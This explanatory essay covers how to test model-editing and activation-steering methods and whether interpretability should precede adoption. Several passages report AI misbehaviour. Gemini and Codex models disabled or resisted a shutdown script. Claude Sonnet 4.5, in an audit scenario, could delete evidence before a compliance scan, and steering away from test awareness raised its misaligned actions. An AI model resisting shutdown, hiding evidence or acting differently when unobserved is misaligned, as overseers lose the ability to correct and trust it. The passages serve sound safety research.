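The scope of a claim should match the models tested. Testing one model is enough to show that an edit *can* work. Claiming that it works on open, dense models with up to 8 billion parameters requires testing a range of model families within those limits, and no one can yet support a claim about all language models.

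### Reproducing the original, then changing one thing

Before trying a method on a new model, a researcher should reproduce the published result on the original one. Suresh and Hariharan did this with AlphaEdit, which made it easier to attribute later failures to the new models or the scoring code. Reproduction can be hard. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) attempts to repeat, on open models, an experiment suggesting that a language model plans its rhyme word before it writes the line. The original paper did not report the steering strengths or baseline probabilities, so the replicators had to guess them. They reproduced the shape of the published curve but found no sign of the internal features that were supposed to explain it.

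Their success measure was also misleading at first. It counted a line of verse as redirected if the line ended in the rhyme group they had injected. Steering often put the injected word at the start of the line, and lines that merely repeated that word counted as successes. Once they controlled for this, the effect changed sign.

After a successful reproduction, the most informative approach is to change one factor at a time, starting with the smallest, the random seed. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) shows that even the seed can matter. Three mean-difference vectors built in one seed of Pythia-70M and added unchanged to other seeds altered those models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original's. This measures how much the predictions changed, not whether they changed as intended. Each seed has its own internal coordinates, so a fair test of the method has to rebuild the vector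 in every seed.

The next thing to vary is model size. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* cites a 2026 finding by Agarwal that steering across architectures succeeds for most concepts in models above roughly 1.7 billion parameters and gets worse below that, so a failure on a very small model may be weak evidence about larger ones. After size, the method can be tested on other families, then on models trained differently (a base model against its instruction-tuned version, say), and finally on other architectures, such as Mamba. Families differ in many ways at once, so testing another family can show that a method fails but rarely why. AlphaEdit's failure on Gemma 2 is still unexplained for this reason.

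### Fair baselines

A new method can look good because the methods it is compared with were badly set up. Specialised editors usually beat ordinary fine-tuning by a wide margin, and for years researchers took this to mean that fine-tuning was unsuited to editing. Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, got competitive scores from fine-tuning with two small changes. They trained the model to predict only the new answer instead of the whole sentence, and added paraphrases and unedited facts to the training data.

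Yang, Tang and colleagues found a more basic fault in how editing studies ran the fine-tuning baseline. Normal fine-tuning goes through the whole dataset several times. The editing code instead trained on each fact until the model had learned it, then moved on without returning to it, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. On 1,000 zsRE facts in Llama 3 8B Instruct, switching to the normal procedure and changing nothing else raised one fine-tuning variant's efficacy from 75.3% to 99.7% and another's from 3.8% to 90.5%. Two other variants stayed at 1% or below, one because it trains only on the last token of the answer.

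Their tuned version, which changes a single layer, beat the specialised editors, but the comparison favours it in two ways. They chose the layer by trying 160 locations in Llama 3, which is a lot of tuning for one method. The corrected procedure also keeps returning to old facts, which an editor that handles each fact once as it arrives can't do. They respond that an editor can store the facts and fine-tune again whenever a new one comes in, which takes little enough computation to be practical.

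The baseline should also include methods that get the same result without editing the model, such as prompting for behaviours and text retrieval for facts. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, text retrieval beat weight edits for facts.

### Settings, criteria and side effects

Every editing method has settings, such as the layer and the strength, and picking the best ones on the test questions inflates the score. Suppose 2,000 settings all have a true accuracy of 50%, and a researcher tries each on the same 50 questions. If the results were independent, the best setting would score about 74% by luck. Neighbouring settings give similar results, so the real inflation is smaller, but searches this large on tests this small do happen, as in the 36-model test of function vectors. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the settings on one set of questions and reporting the score on another.

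Deciding what counts as success after seeing the results causes a similar problem. Sadeghi and Becker set a rule for each hypothesis in advance. They would count one of their claims as universal only if it held in all three models.

Side effects need the same care, because stronger steering usually produces more of the intended behaviour and more damage. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* runs each method at many strengths and plots the effect against the damage, using 15 measures that include fluency, maths and truthfulness. On Gemma 2 9B, for example, one learned method raised the expression of the target concept by 1.30 points on a scale of 0 to 2, while worsening the normalised side-effect measures by an average of 0.12. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how much damage other methods do at the same effect. The ranking could still change with the set-up, because all the single-layer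 methods steer at layer 20 in both models. That is about three-quarters of the way through the smaller model and half-way through the larger, and three of the learned methods had already been tuned at that layer.

The choice of threshold also affects how methods compare. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports each method's largest effect at steering strengths that keep fluency and relevance to the prompt above 85 out of 100. On its emotion tests, which measure effect as a percentage increase, raising the threshold from 75 to 90 reduced the effect by 94 points for the mean-difference method and 64 for the paper's own method. The effect of SEA, a weak method, didn't change because its outputs had never come near the limit. Results at a single threshold don't show how much a ranking depends on that threshold.

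Finally, researchers need to report failures and distinguish them from invalid tests. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) examines claims that particular attention heads play particular roles. The claims passed the usual checks but failed a transfer test. The same test did detect known function vectors, which makes the failure more credible. The test on Llama turned out to be invalid. It could easily have been mistaken for another failure, but the paper reports that it provides no cross-model evidence.

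### Testing with the answer in view

Even with a good sample of models, the score may not measure what a user would see. Many editing papers use **teacher forcing**, which gives the model the correct answer's earlier tokens when testing whether it predicts the next one. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the model predicts all the answer tokens in one pass, so a mistake in one token can't affect the next.

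Suppose an editor tries to teach a model that Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen won the first Nobel Prize in physics, and treat each word as one token. Asked who won, the edited model would start with "Albert". Under teacher forcing, it gets the first token wrong but is then given "Wilhelm", and it correctly predicts "Conrad" and then "Röntgen". It scores two out of three, although it would have named somebody else if it had generated the whole answer itself.

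Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much this and other shortcuts inflate the scores. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets, and used editors to correct each model's wrong answers. Across six editors and three models, average success was 95.6% with the usual scoring and 38.9% when the models wrote their own answers under realistic conditions. Success also fell on the older datasets, from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so most of the fall came from the scoring and not from harder questions.

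They then changed the conditions separately on Llama 3 8B, with 3,000 questions and one edit at a time. The table below puts their results in sequence to show how much each change lowers the success rate, given in percent. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a fine-tuning variant, and GRACE, like WISE, stores new facts in added components.

| Test conditions | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
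|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt as the edit, teacher forcing, share of matching tokens | 100 | 99 | 97 | 91 | 100 |
| Task instructions before the question | 94 | 93 | 91 | 84 | 41 |
| Model writes its own answer | 80 | 85 | 79 | 59 | 4 |
| Another model judges whether the answer is right | 75 | 78 | 70 | 48 | 0 |
| Model decides where to stop | 53 | 56 | 53 | 11 | 0 |

GRACE starts level with the best and ends at zero, so the usual scoring hides differences between methods as well as inflating all their scores. The other four methods lose the most in the last row. Older tests cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, so they don't score what the model writes next. One edited model gave the right date for April Fools' Day, then wrote that it ends at noon on April 2nd. Some of the loss may have little to do with editing, because models that haven't learned to stop will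 keep writing after any answer.

Making the edits one after another was worse still. After 1,000 of them, FT-M averaged 40.5% under realistic conditions and the other methods 9.3%.

Newer editors still score lower when the model writes freely than with teacher forcing. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, edited Llama 3.1 8B Instruct one fact at a time through a whole dataset. AlphaEdit scored 91% with teacher forcing and 60% when the model wrote freely, while GRACE scored 31% and 4%.

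### Edits that only appear to hold

An edited model can pass a free-writing test even when the old fact is still easy to elicit. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call this superficial editing in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. In their example, ROME changes Llama 3's answer for the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, and the edited model completes "The President of the United States is" with Trump. When the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" is placed before that sentence, the model answers Biden again.

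Xie and colleagues tried three kinds of opening text: a question like that one, the old answer repeated, and the old answer's Wikipedia summary. AlphaEdit had 100% efficacy on Llama 3 8B Instruct, yet the old answer came back in 73% of cases after the Wikipedia summary, 68% after the repetition and 35% after the question. These rates overstate the problem for edits in general, because the test set kept only cases that met the paper's definition of a superficial edit, but they are more useful for comparing editors. With the Wikipedia text, AlphaEdit and PMET (a variant of MEMIT) reverted most often, at 73% and 70%, although they best preserved unrelated facts. Fine-tuning reverted in 49% of cases but did much more damage elsewhere. Edits that change little else in the model may also leave more of the old fact in place.

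Xie and colleagues traced the return of the old answer mainly to attention heads in the later layers, which the edits hadn't changed. That fits the earlier evidence that ROME overrides a memory without erasing it.

An edit can also change answers it should leave alone. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, used MEMIT to insert single false facts, such as that Spike Hughes came from Philadelphia instead of London. They then tested other questions about the same person. Given "The profession of Spike Hughes is", an edited model should still give "musician" a higher probability than "Philadelphia". Llama 3.1 8B gave the inserted answer a higher probability than the correct one in 73% of such cases, Mistral 7B in 70% and Qwen3.5-9B in 75%. Before editing, the rates were 2 to 6%.

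The standard specificity test misses this almost completely. On its questions about other subjects, such as where Max Mosley comes from, the model favored the new answer in only 18 to 21% of cases, compared with 10 to 16% before editing. MEMIT seems to have taught the model something close to "when Spike Hughes comes up, say Philadelphia". That rule and the intended one fit the sentence used for the edit equally well.

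Much of this overfitting comes from the learning rate of 0.5 that MEMIT uses when it searches for the new value. ROME and MEMIT introduced this setting, and most later methods, including AlphaEdit, copied it. Ye, Yang and colleagues found that it pushes the value far outside the model's normal range of activations, and that lowering the rate to 0.01 fixes this. With only that change, MEMIT did better on every measure they compared than MEMIT-LTI, which was designed to reduce overfitting but kept the old learning rate.

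Edits sometimes look better under realistic testing. The same researchers asked two-step questions in an ordinary chat format, such as which famous food is associated with the city Spike Hughes comes from. A judge model rated from 0 to 100 how well the answers agreed with the new fact. On the three larger models, ROME's edits scored 55 to 66, while the unedited models scored 3 to 6. The same edits looked badly overfitted under the older method, which compares the probabilities of possible completions. Chat models have learned to reason through a question, and they have little chance to do so when they only complete a sentence. This is also a reason for caution about the poor portability scores that Ren and colleagues found, though Ren and colleagues tested after a long series of edits and Ye, Yang and colleagues after one.

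### The text behind a steering vector

Steering studies also have a hidden setting, the text that the vector comes from. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) varied only the source of the activations and searched the same layers, strengths and vector formulas throughout. For example, to make a model use emoji, one can record activations either from replies full of emoji or from a prompt that asks for emoji, at the point just before the model starts to reply.

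Across three models and four kinds of task, steering vectors made by averaging over the tokens of the finished reply had a success rate of 0.20, compared with 0.48 for vectors taken from the last token of the prompt. Ye, Ran and colleagues argue that the prompt's last token works better because it captures the model when it is about to produce the behaviour, while the finished reply shows the behaviour itself. They reported the best score from a search over layers and strengths, which they say may overstate the results, so they repeated the main comparison with settings chosen on separate questions. The success rate was still higher with the prompt's last token, by 0.20 to 0.29 depending on the model.

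A researcher who builds vectors from finished replies and sees no effect on a new model therefore can't conclude that the model is hard to steer. The scores depend even more on which model judges them. When Gemma 3 27B replaced Qwen2.5 14B as judge, the success rate of the finished-reply vectors for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.12 to 0.59. The rate for prompt-based vectors rose from 0.34 to 0.80, so the gap between the two hardly changed. Comparisons made with one judge can hold under another, but success rates from studies with different judges aren't comparable.

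### A checklist for reading a paper

- How many model *families* did the method work on, and what is $0.05^{1/n}$ for that number?
- Which kinds of model does the claim cover, and does the sample include them?
- Did the researchers first reproduce the original result with their own set-up?
- Where the method failed, did the unedited model get sensible scores on the same test?
- Did prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning get as much tuning as the new method?
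- Did the researchers choose the layer, strength and source text on different data from the data they report?
- Did the model write its own answer and stop by itself?
- Did they ask other questions about the edited subject, and put the old answer in the prompt?
- Do they compare methods at the same level of damage, and at more than one level?

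## Should we understand why a technique works before adopting it?

Good tests can justify using an edit that nobody can explain, as long as a mistake would do little harm and the tests resemble the conditions of use. Users have more need to know why an edit works when a mistake could do more harm or the tests are less like those conditions. Researchers disagree about how much effort to put into that understanding. On 1 December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would judge its methods by what they achieve. Four days later, Gao (2025) defended the older goal of fully understanding how networks work in *An ambitious vision for interpretability*. His team at OpenAI still pursues that goal.

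### The case for understanding first

The argument for understanding a technique first is that editing recipes fail outside the settings where their inventors tested them, nobody can test every future model in advance, and someone who knows why a recipe works can say where it will fail. Gao compares an unexplained fix to repairing software by switching settings on and off until it runs again. The repair may hold, but nobody can tell what would break it.

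The first premise is true. For example, AlphaEdit failed on Gemma 2, and function vectors often failed in the 36-model study. But tests revealed these failures, and most still have no agreed explanation. The premise therefore supports testing techniques more widely at least as directly as it supports explaining why they work.

The second premise is weaker than it sounds for new models, because an editor can wait until a model exists, rerun the recipe and test the result. It is stronger for new situations, because a deployed model receives far more kinds of prompt than anyone can write tests for, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Researchers choosing methods now for much more capable systems can't test the methods on those systems. Gao expects artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, to look very different from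 current models, and he thinks knowledge is more likely to carry over than a trick. That is plausible, but mechanisms also vary between models, and even two training runs of the same design can put the same kind of attention head in different layers.

The third premise has a mixed record in editing. Park and Jo's explanation of why edits to diffusion models failed on longer answers led to a repair that worked on other diffusion models. But tracing where a model recalls a fact did little to predict where to edit that fact. A partial explanation can also lead to a wrong prediction. An editor who believed that normalising the MLP's output prevents weight edits from working would have ruled out OLMo 2, where MEMIT worked.

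So the premise holds for mechanisms that researchers understand thoroughly, but there are few of those. Gao says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding his field can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He does see progress. The name-completion circuit that researchers mapped in 2022 had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLPs. His team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it did so in models that it trained from scratch to be easy to interpret, and he can only guess that the approach will extend to existing ones.

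A commenter under Gao's post doubts that anyone can fully understand an AI system, because it absorbs more detail about the world than a person could hold. Even a confident answer to one question about the system requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it. Experiments that disable one component can also mislead, because other components may compensate. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* similarly argues that the problems of looking inside a model seem no easier than those of testing it from outside, and that interpretability belongs in a portfolio of safeguards.

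### The case for adopting on results

Nanda and colleagues ask researchers to name a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping models from acting differently when tested. Researchers then pick a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that should track the goal, and try the simplest methods first, including prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning. They should adopt a more complicated method only if it does better on the task.

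The team came to this view partly through disappointing results of its own. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and kept reducing the error with which they reproduce a model's activations, without knowing how much a smaller error mattered. It learned more from testing them on tasks. The team had predicted that classifiers built on autoencoder features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. The autoencoders remained useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, but the team cut back its work on them.

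Another of their examples needed no access to the model's internals. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned it that asking for the next one would shut it down. Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script, and its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, Gemini complied every time. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. Nanda and colleagues could only speculate about the reason, because outsiders can't inspect those models. Either side could use this case, since the fix that worked every time on Gemini didn't always work on the Codex models, and a simple test was enough to show this.

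### Steering in Anthropic's audit

Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Before the release, Anthropic gave the model scenarios in which it could misbehave. In one, the model plays a company assistant that has leaked its employer's techniques to students. It learns that a compliance scan is coming and that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Claude took no misaligned action (one that goes against what its developers intend) in 100 such scenarios. But in more than 80% of its responses, it also remarked that the situation looked like a test, so its good behaviour might have depended on noticing that.

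To find out, the researchers steered the model away from that recognition. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* lists 14 vectors that they thought might represent it. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The researchers computed the other four from pairs of short prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one, by subtracting the activations on the second from those on the first. For each vector, they reran the scenarios while subtracting it from the model's activations at every token.

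| Test | Responses that mention a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, most effective vector | Misaligned actions, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

On the first test, all 14 vectors made Claude mention testing less often, but most either raised the rate of misaligned actions to between 1 and 5% or did not raise it. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random autoencoder features of the same length as the chosen ones. These had a smaller effect on mentions of testing and produced no misaligned actions. If each control ran on all 100 prompts, that is zero in about 1,000 responses, so neither chance nor general disruption is a good explanation for a rate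 of 8 or 9%.

The controls can't rule out that a vector mixes the recognition of tests with something else, such as ethical restraint. Anthropic considers this unlikely, because the paired prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour. Still, when steering made Claude delete the incriminating files, it did so without discussing the decision, which is unusual when an unsteered model misbehaves. Anthropic says the vector may simply have impaired the model's reasoning. It also says it tuned the steering strengths "ad hoc" to get the largest observable effect without garbling the text. It doesn't specify whether misbehaviour was one of the effects it sought, and if it was, the 8–9% is partly a result of that tuning.

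Nanda and colleagues conclude that "partial understanding sufficed", which is right about the main finding. To show that the 0% misbehaviour rate was too low, the researchers needed a vector that reduced Claude's recognition of tests, controls that didn't cause misbehaviour, and coherent text. They didn't need to know the mechanism, which Anthropic says it does not yet understand. But Nanda and colleagues also say that Claude deliberately chose the most ethical action in order to pass, which the audit doesn't establish. Anthropic points out that recognising a test could just remind a model of its principles. The two accounts have very different implications for how Claude behaves in real use, and only an explanation of the mechanism, or far more realistic tests, would settle which is true.

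Their claim that the simplest method, a vector made from a single pair of prompts, beat the autoencoder features is also oversimplified. In a second experiment, another model played the user over several turns and probed for bad behaviour. Two vectors stood out for raising several kinds of concerning behaviour. One came from the fictional and real prompts, and the other was the autoencoder feature for fake or suspicious content.

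The steering recipe has to be retuned for each model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tried similar steering on the open models Olmo 3 and Qwen3. Pushing activations towards the test-like side made the models mention testing more, but the size of the effect varied by model. At some combinations of layer and steering strength, Qwen3-32B returned empty responses.

### Objections to judging by results

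A proxy can stop tracking its goal. Nanda and colleagues themselves warn about this, giving the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark but miss real deception. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways their own proxies could fail. Amer (2026), in *Balancing rigor and utility*, supports their approach but objects that they never explain how to tell when a proxy has stopped tracking its goal.

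This has already happened in weight editing, where editors that scored well under teacher forcing did much worse when the models had to write their own answers. This supports Amer's worry, but a more realistic test, rather than a theory of how models store facts, exposed the drift.

The audit avoided one version of the problem by not searching for whichever vector causes the most misbehaviour. Nanda and colleagues warn against this because one can always find a vector that makes a model behave badly. They recommend tuning the steering to suppress recognition of the test, and using the rate of misbehaviour only as a measurement. This is good advice but hard to follow, because several vectors stopped Claude from mentioning tests without changing what it did.

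A proxy can also measure the wrong thing from the start. *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* (2023) argues that fact editing has this problem as a way to make AI systems safe. Suppose a developer wants to stop a chatbot from helping people find poisonous mushrooms. The developer lists every such mushroom with its habitats and locations, and edits the model until each of these facts points to a random word. The editor might score 100%. But the edits don't remove the model's goals, so if it is trying to harm people, it can still tell them that foraging is easy and that the warnings are a conspiracy. A user's question can also bring back the idea that some mushrooms are poisonous, and a pasted document can bring back the details.

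The argument is sound for a model that has such a goal. It is weaker for a developer who only worries about users looking things up, although even that developer would need a complete list of facts, which the 2023 post calls unrealistic. The post proposes editing things closer to goals and actions and testing edited models as agents. Steering has since moved in that direction, as the audit shows. Researchers had to consider the purpose of the edit to see that the target should change. A better score on CounterFact or a better understanding of MLPs would not have shown this.

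A commenter under the Google DeepMind post raises a different objection, that planning research around its expected use steers people away from important discoveries. The commenter's examples are Newton and Darwin, who could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though their team disagrees about how many. They expect there to be too much curiosity-driven work anyway, because researchers enjoy it. Amer adds that Newton was not working against a deadline. The best evidence for the commenter's view is the audit, the pragmatists' own favourite case. By their account, it began when someone at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards treating its situation as real use, and the measurable task came later.

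Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), argues that the two aims compete. Researchers who look inside models do extra work and must still beat simple methods that skip it, so the projects that survive are those that improved a metric, whether or not anyone learned anything from them. His example is a tool Anthropic presented in May 2026 that translates activations into readable text. Its developers admit that the text can describe things that aren't in the activation, and that nobody can trace which part of the activation produced it. Yogesh thinks the tool may fail both as a way to understand models and as a way to monitor them.

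This is a reasonable account of researchers' incentives, but a tool with a known flaw doesn't show that the metric displaced understanding. Showing that would require evidence about which projects people abandoned and why. Nanda and colleagues also reply that a proxy task can test understanding. In one study, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and challenged colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. Researchers can test an explanation of a mechanism in a similar way, by checking whether it predicts what an intervention will do.

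### The same argument in medicine

Medicine has a much longer record of using treatments before anyone could explain them. In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that to establish that a treatment causes an effect, one normally has to show that the two are correlated after allowing for other causes and that some mechanism links them. Evidence-based medicine, the dominant approach to ranking medical evidence, relies mainly on clinical trials and ranks reasoning about mechanisms last or leaves it out.

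*Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (Howick, 2011) argues that good trials can be enough to justify adopting a treatment before anyone knows how it works. People took aspirin for a century before anyone identified how it relieves pain, and nobody yet understands general anaesthesia well. Waiting for an explanation can also be deadly. Ignaz Semmelweis had comparative evidence that antiseptic procedures prevented fever in new mothers, but doctors rejected it, arguably because no germ theory existed to explain it.

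Reasoning from mechanisms has also misled doctors. Oestrogen lowers blood fats, widens blood vessels and makes clots less likely, so doctors expected hormone replacement therapy to protect older women's hearts. Studies seemed to support this by comparing women who chose the therapy with women who didn't. Then a large randomised trial, published in 2002, suggested that women on the therapy were more likely to die of heart disease and stroke. Some researchers still think that it helps women in their fifties, but the trial suggested that it harms women over 60. Howick argues that the body has many mechanisms, and that understanding some of them is little help in predicting the total effect. Similarly, understanding how one MLP stores a fact isn't enough to predict what the other layers will do after an edit.

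Howick does accept mechanistic reasoning when the causal chain is nearly complete. Large goitres (swellings of the thyroid gland) obstruct the airway. Radiotherapy shrinks them, and doctors already had trial evidence that it was generally safe. Howick thinks this was enough to conclude that radiotherapy would help patients breathe, and he questions whether it was ethical to run the trial that later confirmed this.

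In *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, Williamson (2019) replies to critics of the 2007 proposal that it requires evidence that a mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. Trials can sometimes supply that evidence. The requirement would rule out a causal conclusion from a trial of prayers said in 2000 for patients who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996. The patients in the prayer group had shorter stays, but any mechanism that could have caused this is incompatible with science. On this reading, model editors meet the requirement almost automatically, because an edit changes numbers that the network uses to compute its output, so some mechanism always connects the edit to the output.

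The details of a mechanism matter when a result has to carry over to a new population, and here Williamson is more useful to model editors. Extrapolating from rats to humans seems circular, because to know that the two species are alike in the relevant ways, we would already have to know what the substance does in humans. Following the philosopher Daniel Steel, Williamson answers that we can work out the mechanism in the animal and then compare only the stages where the two species are likely to differ.

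The International Agency for Research on Cancer judged that benzo[a]pyrene causes cancer in humans without any human studies of exposure and cancer, because the mechanism was well understood in animals and similar in humans. It did not extend to humans the finding that d-limonene causes cancer in male rats, because the damage depends on a protein that only male rats have. Similarly, someone editing models could work out how a method works on Llama, then check only the steps where Gemma's design differs. But such judgements can be reversed. The agency lowered its rating of a plasticiser, DEHP, in 2000 because the known mechanism seemed irrelevant to humans, then raised it again in 2011 after researchers had found other pathways.

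The comparison with medicine breaks down in several places, and they don't all favour the same side. Doctors extrapolate because they can't run the decisive trial on the people they want to treat, whereas an editor with access to the weights can usually test the target model itself, as often as needed, and discard the copy. That weakens the case for understanding first. Understanding should also cost less, since, as Chris Potts argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. (People designed the architecture, though, and training set the weights.)

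On the other hand, all patients belong to one species, so a drug's effects in 3,000 of them are good evidence of its effects in the next. Models from different families share nothing comparable, so editing 3,000 facts in one model, like treating one patient 3,000 times, is weaker evidence of how the technique will work in another.

### Asking for more understanding as the stakes rise

Williamson also separates establishing a causal claim from acting on it. It can be right to start a treatment before anyone has established that it works if it has few downsides or if the patient would be much worse off without it. This suggests a position between the two camps, in which how much understanding an editor needs would depend on how much harm a failure would do, how hard it is to undo, and how much the conditions of use differ from the test conditions.

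A simple calculation shows how these factors work. Suppose an edit brings a benefit $b$ if it works and does damage $c$ if it fails, and it works with probability $p$ in the conditions of use. It is worth adopting if

$$p\,b > (1-p)\,c, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If the damage $c$ equals the benefit $b$, $p$ has to exceed 0.5. If $c$ is 99 times $b$, $p$ has to exceed 0.99. An edit that is hard to undo has a larger $c$ because the damage lasts longer.

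Now suppose the editor has only test results and wants the 95% lower bound, $0.05^{1/n}$, to exceed the threshold. Five successes in five tests are enough for a threshold of 0.5, but a threshold of 0.99 takes 299 successes without a failure. Running 299 tests is easy if each uses a prompt typical of what users will send to one model, but impossible if each has to use a different, unrelated model.

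So high stakes alone don't make understanding necessary, because more testing can meet a higher threshold. But no number of successes in one set of conditions puts a bound on $p$ in another, so something else has to connect the two. A known mechanism is the obvious candidate, if its key steps are the same in both.

One difficulty with this position is that high stakes can also be a reason to act quickly, as they were for Semmelweis's patients. In the formula, the harm the edit prevents counts toward $b$, and a larger $b$ lowers the threshold.

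A more detailed explanation also isn't necessarily a better one. Doctors had a detailed explanation of why hormone therapy should work, and the detail probably made them more confident than they should have been. Requiring an explanation before a risky model edit could likewise produce plausible explanations without making the edits much safer. It would be better to require an explanation that has correctly predicted a failure nobody had yet observed. By that standard, most accounts of why weight edits work would not yet justify a risky edit in untested conditions.

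The last difficulty is that other precautions can replace understanding. A developer can limit an edit to a few users, watch for problems and keep the old weights ready to restore. These measures reduce $c$ instead of raising $p$, and they work best for failures that show up quickly. They help little if the model misbehaves only in rare situations.

In practice, this position treats a temporary probe differently from a permanent edit. The steered copies of Claude in Anthropic's audit never served users, and the steering was easy to undo, so it was clearly reasonable to try an unexplained vector there. But if a company writes 2,000 corrections into a model and publishes the weights, it can't recall the copies people download or the answers those copies have given. AlphaEdit's edits to Llama 3.2 3B passed the usual efficacy test while the model's other abilities collapsed. Broad testing would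 have caught that damage before release. But nobody can yet say what else such edits damage, so a company has good reason to put the new facts in an external text store instead if it can.

Still, a temporary probe can have lasting consequences if a company uses the result to decide whether to release a model. Missing a real problem is also worse than raising a false alarm. If steering produces misbehaviour that Claude would never show in real use, the result is mostly extra investigation. If steering produces no misbehaviour, the auditors may be reassured even though the vector didn't work. On the financial-crimes test, Claude's rate of misbehaviour stayed at zero, and Anthropic counts this among the positive signs that the model is well aligned. To count it as one, we need to know that the vectors stopped Claude from recognising the test, but the system card reports only that they made Claude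 mention testing less often in some cases.
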